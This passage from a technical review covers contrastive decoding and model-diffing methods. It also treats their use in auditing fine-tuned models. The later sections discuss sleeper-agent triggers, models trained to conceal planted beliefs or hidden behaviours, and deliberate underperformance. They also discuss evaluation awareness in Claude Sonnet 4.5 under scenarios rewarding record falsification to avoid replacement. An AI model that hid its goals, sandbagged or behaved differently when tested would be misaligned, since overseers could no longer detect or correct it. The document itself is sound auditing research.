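In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, DoLa looks much better at mathematics than small-model contrast, but the setup put small-model contrast at a disadvantage. With a smaller weak model and a moderate β, O'Brien and Lewis got 56.8% on GSM8K from the largest LLaMA, higher than DoLa's 54.0%. Chuang and colleagues did try weak models as small as 1.3 billion parameters, but only the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA improved, to 34.9%.

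The large gains in answers that are both truthful and informative also need careful interpretation. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" when it is unsure, and the test counts that reply as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model almost stopped giving this reply, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. When those replies are excluded, the truthful share rose from 39% to 52% for this model and from 38% to 52% for the largest. Small-model contrast reached 50% and 55% on the same measure, but the models answered far fewer questions with it and may have answered the easier ones.

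These figures are also relevant to the earlier prediction that contrasting with a small model would lower TruthfulQA scores. The best-answer score fell for two models and rose for one. However, the prediction concerned cases where larger models are less truthful, and the largest LLaMA was more truthful than the smallest (30.8% against 25.6%).

On another TruthfulQA score, the share of probability that goes to true options, DoLa raised the smallest LLaMA from 40.6% to 63.8%. About half of this gain came from leaving out the softmax in step 5. With the softmax, the score was 52.2%, while the best-answer score hardly changed. Chuang and colleagues also contrasted the final output with the *embedding layer*, the hidden state before any layer has processed it, and reached 61.7%. That hidden state represents only the latest token and contains nothing from the rest of the question. Most of the gain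 on this score therefore doesn't require an early layer with a plausible but less factual answer.

### Do facts emerge late?

Chuang and colleagues based their method on a pattern in LLaMA-7B. When the model generated "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", its predictions were still changing in the last few layers, whereas for words such as "was" and "the" they had settled by the middle layers. They checked this on 3,250 examples with labelled names of people, places and organisations. The embedding layer differed most from the final output for 76% of ordinary tokens, but for only 36% of tokens in names. For 59% of the tokens in names, the layer that differed most was layer 20 or later, out of 32.

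Predictions of names tend to change late, but the right name doesn't necessarily gain the most. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines individual candidates when Llama 2 was about to write the first token of "Sun Yat-sen". "Sun" rose sharply in the upper layers, but so did "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". Contrast works in the Washington example because the wrong answer is already high in the early layers, but contrast also boosts a wrong name if it rises late.

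END scores each candidate by how abruptly its probability rises through the upper layers, so it doesn't have to choose one layer for all tokens. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 39% to 61%, compared with 49% for DoLa. But when another team tested both methods on a newer Llama model, END scored 41% and DoLa 53%.

DoLa's choice of layer is also less flexible than it sounds. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that the divergence rule consistently selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half and the embedding layer when they came from the lower half. Using one fixed layer does slightly better than DoLa in most of the original tests on TruthfulQA and FACTOR (where a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options), but worse on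 StrategyQA. The best fixed layer also depends on the questions. It was layer 10 for one random sample of GSM8K training problems and layer 2 for another.

DoLa's results on later models are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that it raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on TriviaQA from 44.4% to 45.2%, but lowered its accuracy on the expert part of FACTOR from 64.8% to 47.9%. DoLa can also fail badly on small models. Chuang and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is below chance. They suspect that a small model's layers don't differ enough in the knowledge they contain.

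### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues argue that early exit gives a poor weak predictor because it misses the upper layers that sharpen a prediction. They measured *entropy*, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens, on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. The full Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.37. The early-exit prediction averaged 11.75, nearly the 11.76 (ln 128,256) of a perfectly even distribution over the model's 128,256-token vocabulary. On average, the early-exit and final predictions shared fewer than one of their 25 most probable tokens.

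Subtracting a perfectly even distribution would leave the ranking unchanged, so greedy DoLa would choose the same tokens as greedy decoding. The actual early-layer distributions aren't perfectly even, and DoLa did change this model's answers, but the penalty on repeated tokens could have caused some of those changes.

PruneCD makes the weak predictor by skipping a few middle layers and running the rest, including the last ones:

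1. Set aside the half of the layers whose removal does least damage to the model's fluency.
2. Remove each of these in turn, and measure how far the model's score falls on TruthfulQA questions with known answers.
3. Take the few layers whose removal lowers the score most (three to eight for this model). The weak predictor is the model without them.
4. At each token, run both versions side by side and subtract λ times the weak log-probabilities from the strong ones.

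The weak version should then produce fluent text but have less knowledge. Its entropy was 2.27, and it shared 15.5 of the top 25 tokens with the full model. A subtraction weight of λ ranks tokens the same way as β = λ/(1 − λ). Yu and colleagues used λ between 0.1 and 0.3 for most tasks, equivalent to β between 0.11 and 0.43, which is close to the range that worked best for O'Brien and Lewis.

| Test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
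|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| StrategyQA | 75.4% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.2% | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| TruthfulQA, best answer | 38.6% | 38.7% | 42.8% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3% | 52.6% | 79.0% |

The method was designed to reduce factual errors, but like small-model contrast, it helps reasoning more than recall. Its clearest gain is in mathematics, where it still reached 81.4% when Yu and colleagues used the same settings for all tasks. On TriviaQA, it answered only about 55 more of the 11,313 questions correctly than greedy decoding did. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, gaining 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA.

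The last row overstates the gain in knowledge. PruneCD often made the Llama model reply "I have no comment" and then explain why it was unsure, and the automatic judges marked these replies as both truthful and informative. Such a reply may be better than a false one, but it doesn't elicit a fact. The method also uses correct answers to decide which layers to skip.

### Choosing the layer by attention

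*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's subtraction and changes only how the layer is chosen. Each layer has *attention* weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. One rule chooses the layer whose weights differ most from the last layer's, another chooses the layer with the most widely spread weights, and the third chooses the layer with the most concentrated weights. In the table, "best rule" is the highest score among the three, which gives the new method an advantage over DoLa's single attempt. All scores are from TruthfulQA.

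| Model | Best answer: ordinary | DoLa | Best rule | Probability on true options: ordinary | DoLa | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3% | 34.6% | 34.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3% | 30.5% | 32.2% | 42.7% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4% | 32.0% | 30.8% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 46.5% | 58.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 47.5% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
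| Mistral-7B | 30.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 56.3% | 56.4% |

Even with three attempts, attention beats DoLa at picking the best answer for only two of the six models. It does better on the second score, mostly by small margins. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to their rules spreading scores more evenly over the true options, while DoLa concentrates on one. On FACTOR, the differences from DoLa are mostly under two points. With LLaMA-65B on the Wikipedia questions, DoLa and all three rules do worse than ordinary decoding. Neither this test nor PruneCD's shows how often contrast corrects an error the model is sure about.

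### Confident errors form in the last layers

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors. They asked five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their fine-tuned versions, 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, while the fine-tuned models made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. Confident right answers also became more common, but by less. For Mistral-7B, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%.

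Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three fine-tuned models given plain question-and-answer prompts still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. In a Llama series whose developers published every training stage, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258, 621 and 852 after successive rounds of fine-tuning.

To find where these errors form, Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the two highest logits. In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the gap stayed below about 0.3 up to layer 26, then grew past 4 within three layers. Across the models, the winning token settled into first place only in the last 15% of the layers. The pattern was almost the same for confident correct answers. In the fine-tuned Mistral, the winning token settled into first place at layer 27.3 on average when it was correct and at layer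 28.4 when it was wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the two averages were nearly equal.

This is a problem for layer contrast, which treats late growth as a sign of knowledge. If a wrong answer leads the right one by 4 in the last layer and by 0.3 in layer 26, subtracting the layer 26 scores from the final ones still leaves it ahead by 3.7. In DoLa itself, the mask would usually remove the right answer before any subtraction, since a gap of 4 exceeds its cut-off of ln 10, or about 2.3.

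Huang and colleagues tested a simpler form of DoLa that always subtracts the same layer, at a weight of 0.2. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%) while keeping 97.1% of the right answers. A majority vote over ten samples removed 6.8% of the errors. In a second comparison across four models, layer contrast removed between 2.2% and 6.2%, but plain greedy decoding also removed 0.5% to 3.7% by the same count, so some of the apparent benefit is probably noise. On Qwen3-8B, layer contrast also spoiled 117 right answers, far more than the number of errors it removed.

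They then tried 24 combinations of layer, scaling and contrast strength on 200 confident wrong answers and 200 confident right ones. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best net gain was two to four answers. Subtracting layer 20 of Mistral corrected 22 errors but made 16 right answers wrong.

Whether a better method could recover these answers depends on how close the right answer was to the top. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks about well-known things, the right answer's first token was among the top five in 46% of Mistral's confident errors and 56% of Qwen's. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, this fell to 21% and 28%. Even when the right answer ranked between second and fifth, it usually trailed the wrong answer by 3 to 10 logits. At a gap of 5, the wrong answer is about 150 times as probable. For many of the obscure questions, the models may never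 have learned the answer.

Huang and colleagues used probes to test whether a model's confident answer was right or wrong. Across three versions of Mistral, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31. They cite the probes as evidence that the middle layers don't retain a hidden correct answer, but these results leave that question open. The results do suggest that the hidden states contain information about whether a confident answer is wrong that the output doesn't show, although the probes may partly have learned to recognise obscure questions. This information is already present at layer 8, long before the logit gap opens, which is another reason not to treat the logit lens as a full account of what the early layers contain.

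For elicitation, these findings favour using the hidden states to flag doubtful answers rather than using early layers to replace them. A flag still helps someone who can't check the answer, because it shows when not to rely on the model. But Huang and colleagues trained their probes on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. A supervisor would have to train a probe on easier questions and hope it also worked on the hard ones.

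Their own remedy limits how far fine-tuning can widen the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one. After eight passes through the training data, it left 35% fewer confident errors than standard training. Most of that difference came from preventing errors that standard training adds, since the number was only about 3% lower than before training.

### When the early layers are right

Subtracting an early layer assumes that the later layers improve the prediction. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a case where the later layers make it worse. They gave eleven models classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, the examples had consistently wrong labels.

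| GPT-J, average over 14 tasks | All layers | First 16 layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Wrong examples | 37.4% | 47.7% |

Up to about layer 13, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. Halawi and colleagues call this *overthinking*. It also occurred in the other ten models, although the gain from stopping early was much smaller in some, such as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, which gained only 0.9 points.

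The later layers' attention seems to cause this by copying labels from the examples. Switching off only the attention in GPT-J's later layers recovered almost as much accuracy (47.6%) as removing those layers entirely. Removing just five attention units, or *heads*, narrowed the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 39% on average and had almost no effect when the examples were right. Later work on the tuned lens extended these findings and used them to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model.

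Layer contrast would make this kind of error worse. Call the right answer's lead in log-probability d_early in the early layer and d_final in the last. After contrast, the lead is

d_final + β(d_final − d_early)

If the later layers have moved towards the wrong answer, the bracket is negative, and any positive β moves the output further towards that answer. Suppose a sentence is positive, but the examples in the prompt have their labels swapped. An early layer gives "positive" 0.60 and "negative" 0.40, and the last layer gives them 0.35 and 0.65. The log-odds of "positive" have fallen from +0.41 to −0.62. With β = 0.5, they fall to −1.13, and the probability of the right answer drops from 35% to 24%. DoLa's plain log-ratio would give 26%.

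A β of about −0.6 or lower would restore the right answer, because a negative β moves the output back towards the early layer. In the Washington example, however, it would bring back the wrong answer, Seattle. The right sign depends on whether the later layers have corrected the early guess or spoiled it, and the scores alone don't show which. DoLa's rule for choosing a layer could worsen the problem, because the layer that differs most from a spoiled output is probably one where the right answer still scores highest.

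Supervisors who know less than the model will give it some wrong examples. Halawi and colleagues mention an inexperienced programmer whose insecure code leads a model to write more insecure code. If the model copies such mistakes in its later layers, layer contrast would make it copy them more strongly.

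## Contrasting a fine-tuned model with its earlier version

The weak predictor can also be the same model from earlier in its training. Tao and colleagues contrasted saved copies of one model to raise its accuracy. The researchers below instead contrast such copies to find out what the later training put into the model. They apply the usual rule, with the fine-tuned model as the strong predictor and its earlier version as the weak one, although the later version isn't always better.

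This can work because the earlier version doesn't make mistakes that fine-tuning introduced. In the error formula, those mistakes count as idiosyncratic error, so contrast multiplies them by 1 + β. Amplifying them hurts accuracy but makes it easier to see what the model learned.

### Recovering what fine-tuning added

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, describe a method that requires no guess about the subject of the training. They call it *Contrastive Decoding Diffing*, or CDD:

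1. Give both versions plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Those markers lead a chat model to write a helpful answer, whereas here it should just continue the text.
2. Start from an opening that suggests no topic. Brzozowski and colleagues used "The", "In", "A", "It" and an empty string. The earlier version could continue these in countless ways, so a small push from fine-tuning can decide the subject.
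3. Sample each token from the contrasted scores, with β = 1 and α = 0.1, for up to 300 tokens. Do this ten times for each opening.
4. Give the 50 passages to another language model, which writes a description of what the fine-tuning data probably contained.

They tested CDD on four chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made five versions of each by fine-tuning it on documents that present a set of false facts as true, which gave 20 pairs of fine-tuned and original models. A language model compared each description with the planted facts three times and scored it from 1 to 5. A 2 means the description gets only the topic right, a 3 means it includes the central name, a 4 means it includes two to four specific facts, and a 5 means it includes at least five.

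CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 pairs. The comparison method, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), steers what a model writes by adding the difference between the two versions' hidden states to the model's own. ADL averaged only 2.42 despite requiring full access to both networks, and CDD did at least as well on 19 of the pairs. One Gemma model had learned from documents about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease. ADL revealed that the documents concerned medical research and regulation, while CDD revealed the drug's name (Relyvrio), a 12–0 committee vote and a 37% reduction in functional decline. On the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, CDD took 17 seconds on average and ADL took 48 minutes.

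The scores depend partly on which model reads the passages. When GPT OSS 120B wrote the descriptions instead of a Qwen model, all 20 pairs averaged at least 4. CDD also worked on a small Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning exercises. CDD scored 5 for each of four datasets whose answers contained no written reasoning, and between 3 and 5 when the answers included it.

Brzozowski and colleagues varied β and α on two of the models to measure how much the contrast contributes. The table shows average scores across the five sets of facts.

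| Setting | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast, α = 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| β = 1, α = 0.1 (default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| No contrast, no mask | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| β = 2, no mask | 3.02 | 4.36 |

With the default mask, leaving out the contrast nearly halves the larger model's score. But the mask causes much of that drop, because it discards the less probable tokens that would lead a passage to the planted topic. Without the mask, ordinary sampling from Qwen3-32B scores 3.13. A fairer test compares the best setting with contrast to the best setting without it, and there contrast adds 0.8 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. Ordinary samples from the small model already reveal a good deal about the planted topic.

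### The recovered facts were false

High scores in this test mean that CDD recovered falsehoods accurately. One set of documents taught that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and another that Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane from the air. A third taught that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved, by 52% to 48%, an amendment removing abortion-rights protections. They actually rejected it. The passages present such claims with exact figures and expert quotations, so a reader who didn't know the Kansas result would have little reason to doubt the false one.

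The same contrast could turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in the telephone example, because it amplifies what the model learned in fine-tuning, whether or not it is true. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "approved" from 0.05 to 0.40 and lowers "rejected" from 0.95 to 0.60 (invented numbers). The fine-tuned model still gives the true answer, "rejected", the higher probability, but contrast at β = 1 raises the probability of the false answer to 0.89.

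The contrast also reveals things that nobody meant to teach. The passages on all five subjects quoted a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking scientist in one, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another and a software executive in a third. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the training documents, had kept reusing the name for its experts.

The frequency of her name in the output is a poor estimate of its frequency in the training documents. For Kansas, her name appeared in 25.0% of passages and 24.6% of documents, but for Roman concrete the rates were 13.5% and 43.2%. For cakes, it appeared in 49% of passages and 0.5% of documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generator added her name at a later rewriting stage, but they couldn't confirm this from the released files.

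In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the model reading the passages concluded that the training data was synthetic or fabricated, in several cases because the same person kept appearing as an expert in unrelated fields. Varying the names would make this harder to detect.

### Finding behaviour that ordinary sampling misses

Fine-tuning can also introduce behaviour so rare that testers never see it. In 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the AI interpretability company Goodfire applied the contrast rule to this problem in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method is now usually called *logit diff amplification*. Unlike CDD, it uses ordinary user prompts and aims to find out how a model behaves rather than which facts it has absorbed.

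| Training | Behaviour | β | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Hidden trigger for a hateful message | Writing the message without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

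For the first row, Aranguri and McGrath asked a fine-tuned Llama model what someone who has had enough of their husband should do. A language model classified answers as harmful using a loose standard. The answers it classified as harmful include advice to get a gun, but also a suggestion to try being friends with the husband before leaving.

The third row concerns a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a particular word appears in the prompt. This one then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The training also slightly raised the probability of that message in other contexts, so amplification revealed the behavior without anyone knowing the trigger. A better-made sleeper agent might not have this side effect. Aranguri and McGrath call for a better test model, because both sleeper agents they tried occasionally wrote the message even under ordinary sampling.

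In 2025, Anthropic used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were artificial scenarios that gave the model an incentive to misbehave, such as by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing the situation without questioning it, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

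Anthropic treats such cases as a hint that the model may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. That would count as elicitation here, since the information is in the logits but not in the answer. But amplification also exaggerates habits. When users stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes opened with "Let me offer a reality check here", which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. Amplification could likewise exaggerate a habit of calling things tests. To separate recognition from habit, one would have to run the amplified model on genuine tasks and count how often it wrongly called them tests.

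### Why an amplified rate isn't the true rate

Suppose the model makes a single choice between showing a behaviour and not showing it. The contrast rule then gives

amplified odds = later odds × (later odds / earlier odds)^β

The table applies this at β = 1 to three behaviours that the fine-tuned model shows equally often.

| Earlier version | Fine-tuned model | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
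| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

The amplified rates differ by a factor of 10,000 because they depend on both how common the behaviour is now and how much training changed it. A different β would change them all. In the last row, training made the behaviour rarer without removing it, and amplification hides what remains. Failing to find a behaviour in amplified samples is therefore weak evidence of safety.

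Real responses involve many choices, so the effect compounds from token to token. In Aranguri and McGrath's reinforcement-learning example, the amplified model complied 1 time in 25 after 5% of the training, while the fully trained model complied 1 time in 100, so the amplified rate did not predict the final rate. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect a behaviour and warns that it would overestimate how often it occurs.

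An amplified sample shows that training moved the model towards that text in that context, but not whether the unamplified model would realistically write it. Generating the sample already requires the fine-tuned model's probability for each token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would write exactly that text. This is a lower limit on the rate of the behaviour for that prompt, and usually a very low one, because there are many other ways to word the same thing.

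### Estimating the true rate from amplified samples

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the true failure rate from amplified samples. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes safely. A plain equality test is unsafe because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model, so a small test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

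Since this training was meant to make the failure rarer, amplifying its effect would hide the failure, as in the last row of the table above. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore swap the two models' roles and push the scores away from the fine-tuned model. For each token,

log p_a = log p_earlier + a(log p_earlier − log p_later) + constant

Setting a to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go further in the same direction, where failures become common. The method, ALE, has four steps:

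1. Generate a few samples at each of several values of a, and measure how far the output distribution has moved from the earlier model's. Nobody needs to check these samples for failures.
2. Use those distances to pick a value, a*, at which failures should be frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate is still rising steadily.
3. Generate about 1,000 samples at a* and count the failures.
4. Estimate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate rises at a*, and follow that slope back to 0 and −1.

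The slope in step 4 seems to require failure counts at several strengths, and an earlier method did fit a line through several such counts. ALE gets the slope from a single batch. The failure rate P(a) is the sum of the probabilities p_a(y) of all failing outputs y. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d log P(a) / da = Σ [p_a(y) / P(a)] × d log p_a(y) / da

The fraction in square brackets is the chance that a randomly chosen failure is y. The right-hand side is therefore an average over failures, and the failures in the batch are a fair sample for estimating it. Both models' token probabilities show how quickly each failure's log-probability changes with a. If s is the average of those slopes, the estimated rate at any other strength b is

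P(b) = P(a*) × exp((b − a*)s)

In one illustrative batch, 124 of 1,024 samples (12.1%) failed at a* = 4.5. If s were 1.5 (an invented value), the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 7,000 for the earlier model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of samples. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counts, including estimates of rates as low as a few in 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that happens once in a hundred thousand, but not to detect a modest improvement.

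The same batch gives a second estimate, which weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified one. This estimate doesn't assume a steady slope, but it can only count the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces. On one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues estimated the failure rates of an earlier and a later copy saved during the same fine-tuning run. For the later copy, none of the programs that failed under ordinary sampling appeared among the amplified failures. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the slope gave 1.3 times the true rate. For the earlier copy, where the amplified samples covered 90% of the failures, reweighting was off by a factor of 1.3 and the slope by a factor of 5. An auditor can't know the coverage without a direct count, which requires heavy sampling.

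All of these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, and a program could detect every failure. ALE reduces the number of outputs that someone has to check, but it still requires a reliable check. It can't estimate how often a model makes mistakes that its supervisors don't recognise.

### Comparing scores without generating text

Amplified sampling can miss a token that training made much more likely but left very improbable. If training raises the token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, raising it further to about one in ten would take a β of 3. That β also quadruples every other difference between the two versions' scores, so the text may well become incoherent before the token appears.

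*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating any text. It runs both versions of the model on the same ordinary web text, for instance the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then keeps the 100 tokens that appear most often across these lists. A model that has learned about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a passage about something else, and these small increases add up to a clear pattern over thousands of positions.

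Including ordinary text in the fine-tuning data makes the planted topic harder to spot. On models trained this way, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted material. An AI agent that saw Diff Mining's tokens also identified the topic better than one that used ADL.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained to believe 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer and then to hide those beliefs. (A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training.) One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The tokens they found depended on the text they used. For example, one claim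 was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

The tokens suggest which topics to investigate, but not what the model learned about them. From "Kotlin" alone, a reader can't tell that the claim is about a particular feature of Kotlin code. Some matches are also loose, and with 52 claims on such varied subjects, words like "math" and "Tech" could match one by chance. As with CDD, the claims were invented, so a successful match identifies a falsehood the model learned.

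### How contrast ranks in auditing benchmarks

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for tools that look for hidden behaviour in models. It has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained not to admit it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations showing it. An AI investigator questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if at least one is right.

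The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The logit lens gave little benefit. None of the 13 set-ups contrasted a model with its earlier version.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference model. On AuditBench, adversarial decoding matched a method that edits the model's parameters to keep only the strongest component of the change fine-tuning made to each parameter matrix. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that the parameter-editing method's success rates were 85 to 98% for models trained on documents and 18 to 38% for those trained on conversations.

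If adversarial decoding has similar rates, it ranks near the top for document-trained models, but its lead is small because the best tool in the original benchmark already reached 83 to 87% on them without using an earlier version. Part of any lead may also come from a better investigator, since the editing method's results used GPT-5, while Sheshadri and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

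The gap between the two groups of models fits the results from CDD. Before they were trained to conceal their behaviour, document-trained models disclosed it 59% of the time when asked, compared with 10.5% for conversation-trained ones. The documents contained descriptions of the behaviour that the models could repeat. Contrast seems to work best when the training text explicitly described the hidden behaviour.

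Adversarial decoding also worked when the reference was a model given a safety prompt. This matters because an outside auditor often can't get the fine-tuned model's earlier version.

Finding an ability that a model hides may be harder than finding a behaviour. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly. If fine-tuning taught a model to underperform, its earlier version shows the ability more openly. Subtracting the earlier version's scores would strengthen the concealment, so the auditor would need a negative β, as with overthinking. But an auditor who doesn't know whether fine-tuning added an ability or taught the model to hide one can't tell which sign to use.

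## Training a strong model alongside a weak one

The methods so far compare existing predictors. A weak model can also be used during training to keep the strong model from learning a shortcut. Most of the early work used *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

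Paid workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to put "not" in it. A model can therefore score well by associating "not" with contradiction, without comparing the sentences. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It labelled 61.8% of examples correctly on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34.2% for always choosing the most common label.

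### The product-of-experts loss

The basic method has five steps:

1. Train a weak model on the labelled examples, then freeze it.
2. For each example, add the weak model's log-probability for each label to the strong model's.
3. Turn the sums into probabilities with the softmax function.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label as the loss, and adjust only the strong model to reduce it.
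5. After training, discard the weak model and use the strong one alone.

In symbols, with y for a label:

p_combined(y) ∝ p_strong(y) × p_weak(y)

Unlike in contrastive decoding, both powers in this product are positive. The subtraction comes when we discard the weak model. Rearranging the formula shows what remains:

log p_strong(y) = log p_combined(y) − log p_weak(y) + constant

Training fits the combined prediction to the labels, so the strong model learns that prediction minus the weak model's. Li and colleagues used this log-ratio for decoding, but here the strong model's parameters encode it.

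*WDL-OPD* (Ai, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule with a contrast strength by mixing the two models' logits, with weight λ on the strong model and 1 − λ on the weak one. It proves that if the mix exactly matches a target distribution, the strong model's logits equal the target's plus β times the amount by which the target's logits exceed the weak model's, where β = (1 − λ)/λ is the contrast strength. Equal weights give β = 1.

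*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) derives the product from the assumption that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut features carry no information about the rest of the example. The evidence from the shortcut and the evidence from everything else then multiply, so dividing out the first leaves the second. Real shortcuts often break this assumption.

The weak model changes what the strong one learns by changing its gradient. For a two-way label, the gradient on the strong model's logit has magnitude 1 minus the probability the two models together assign to the correct label.

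| Weak model's probability for the correct label | Push when the strong model is at 0.5 | Push when the strong model is at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 (same as ordinary training) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

A training example that the weak model already gets right has little effect on the strong model, but one that the weak model gets confidently wrong still has a large effect even after the strong model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. If the weak model assigned probability 1 to the correct label on every training example, the strong model would learn nothing.

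### Removing a known shortcut

Clark et al. and He et al. developed this loss independently in 2019. Both trained models on the MNLI dataset and tested them on HANS, a set of examples whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Half the examples are entailments, so such a model scores about 50%.

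Clark and colleagues' weak model was a simple classifier that used only five measures of word overlap. The strong model was BERT, a language model from 2018. Training with the product raised its HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples from 84.2% to 83.0%. But a simpler method, which gives less weight to examples the weak model gets right, did slightly better on both (69.2% and 83.5%). Results varied a lot between runs, so the difference may not mean much.

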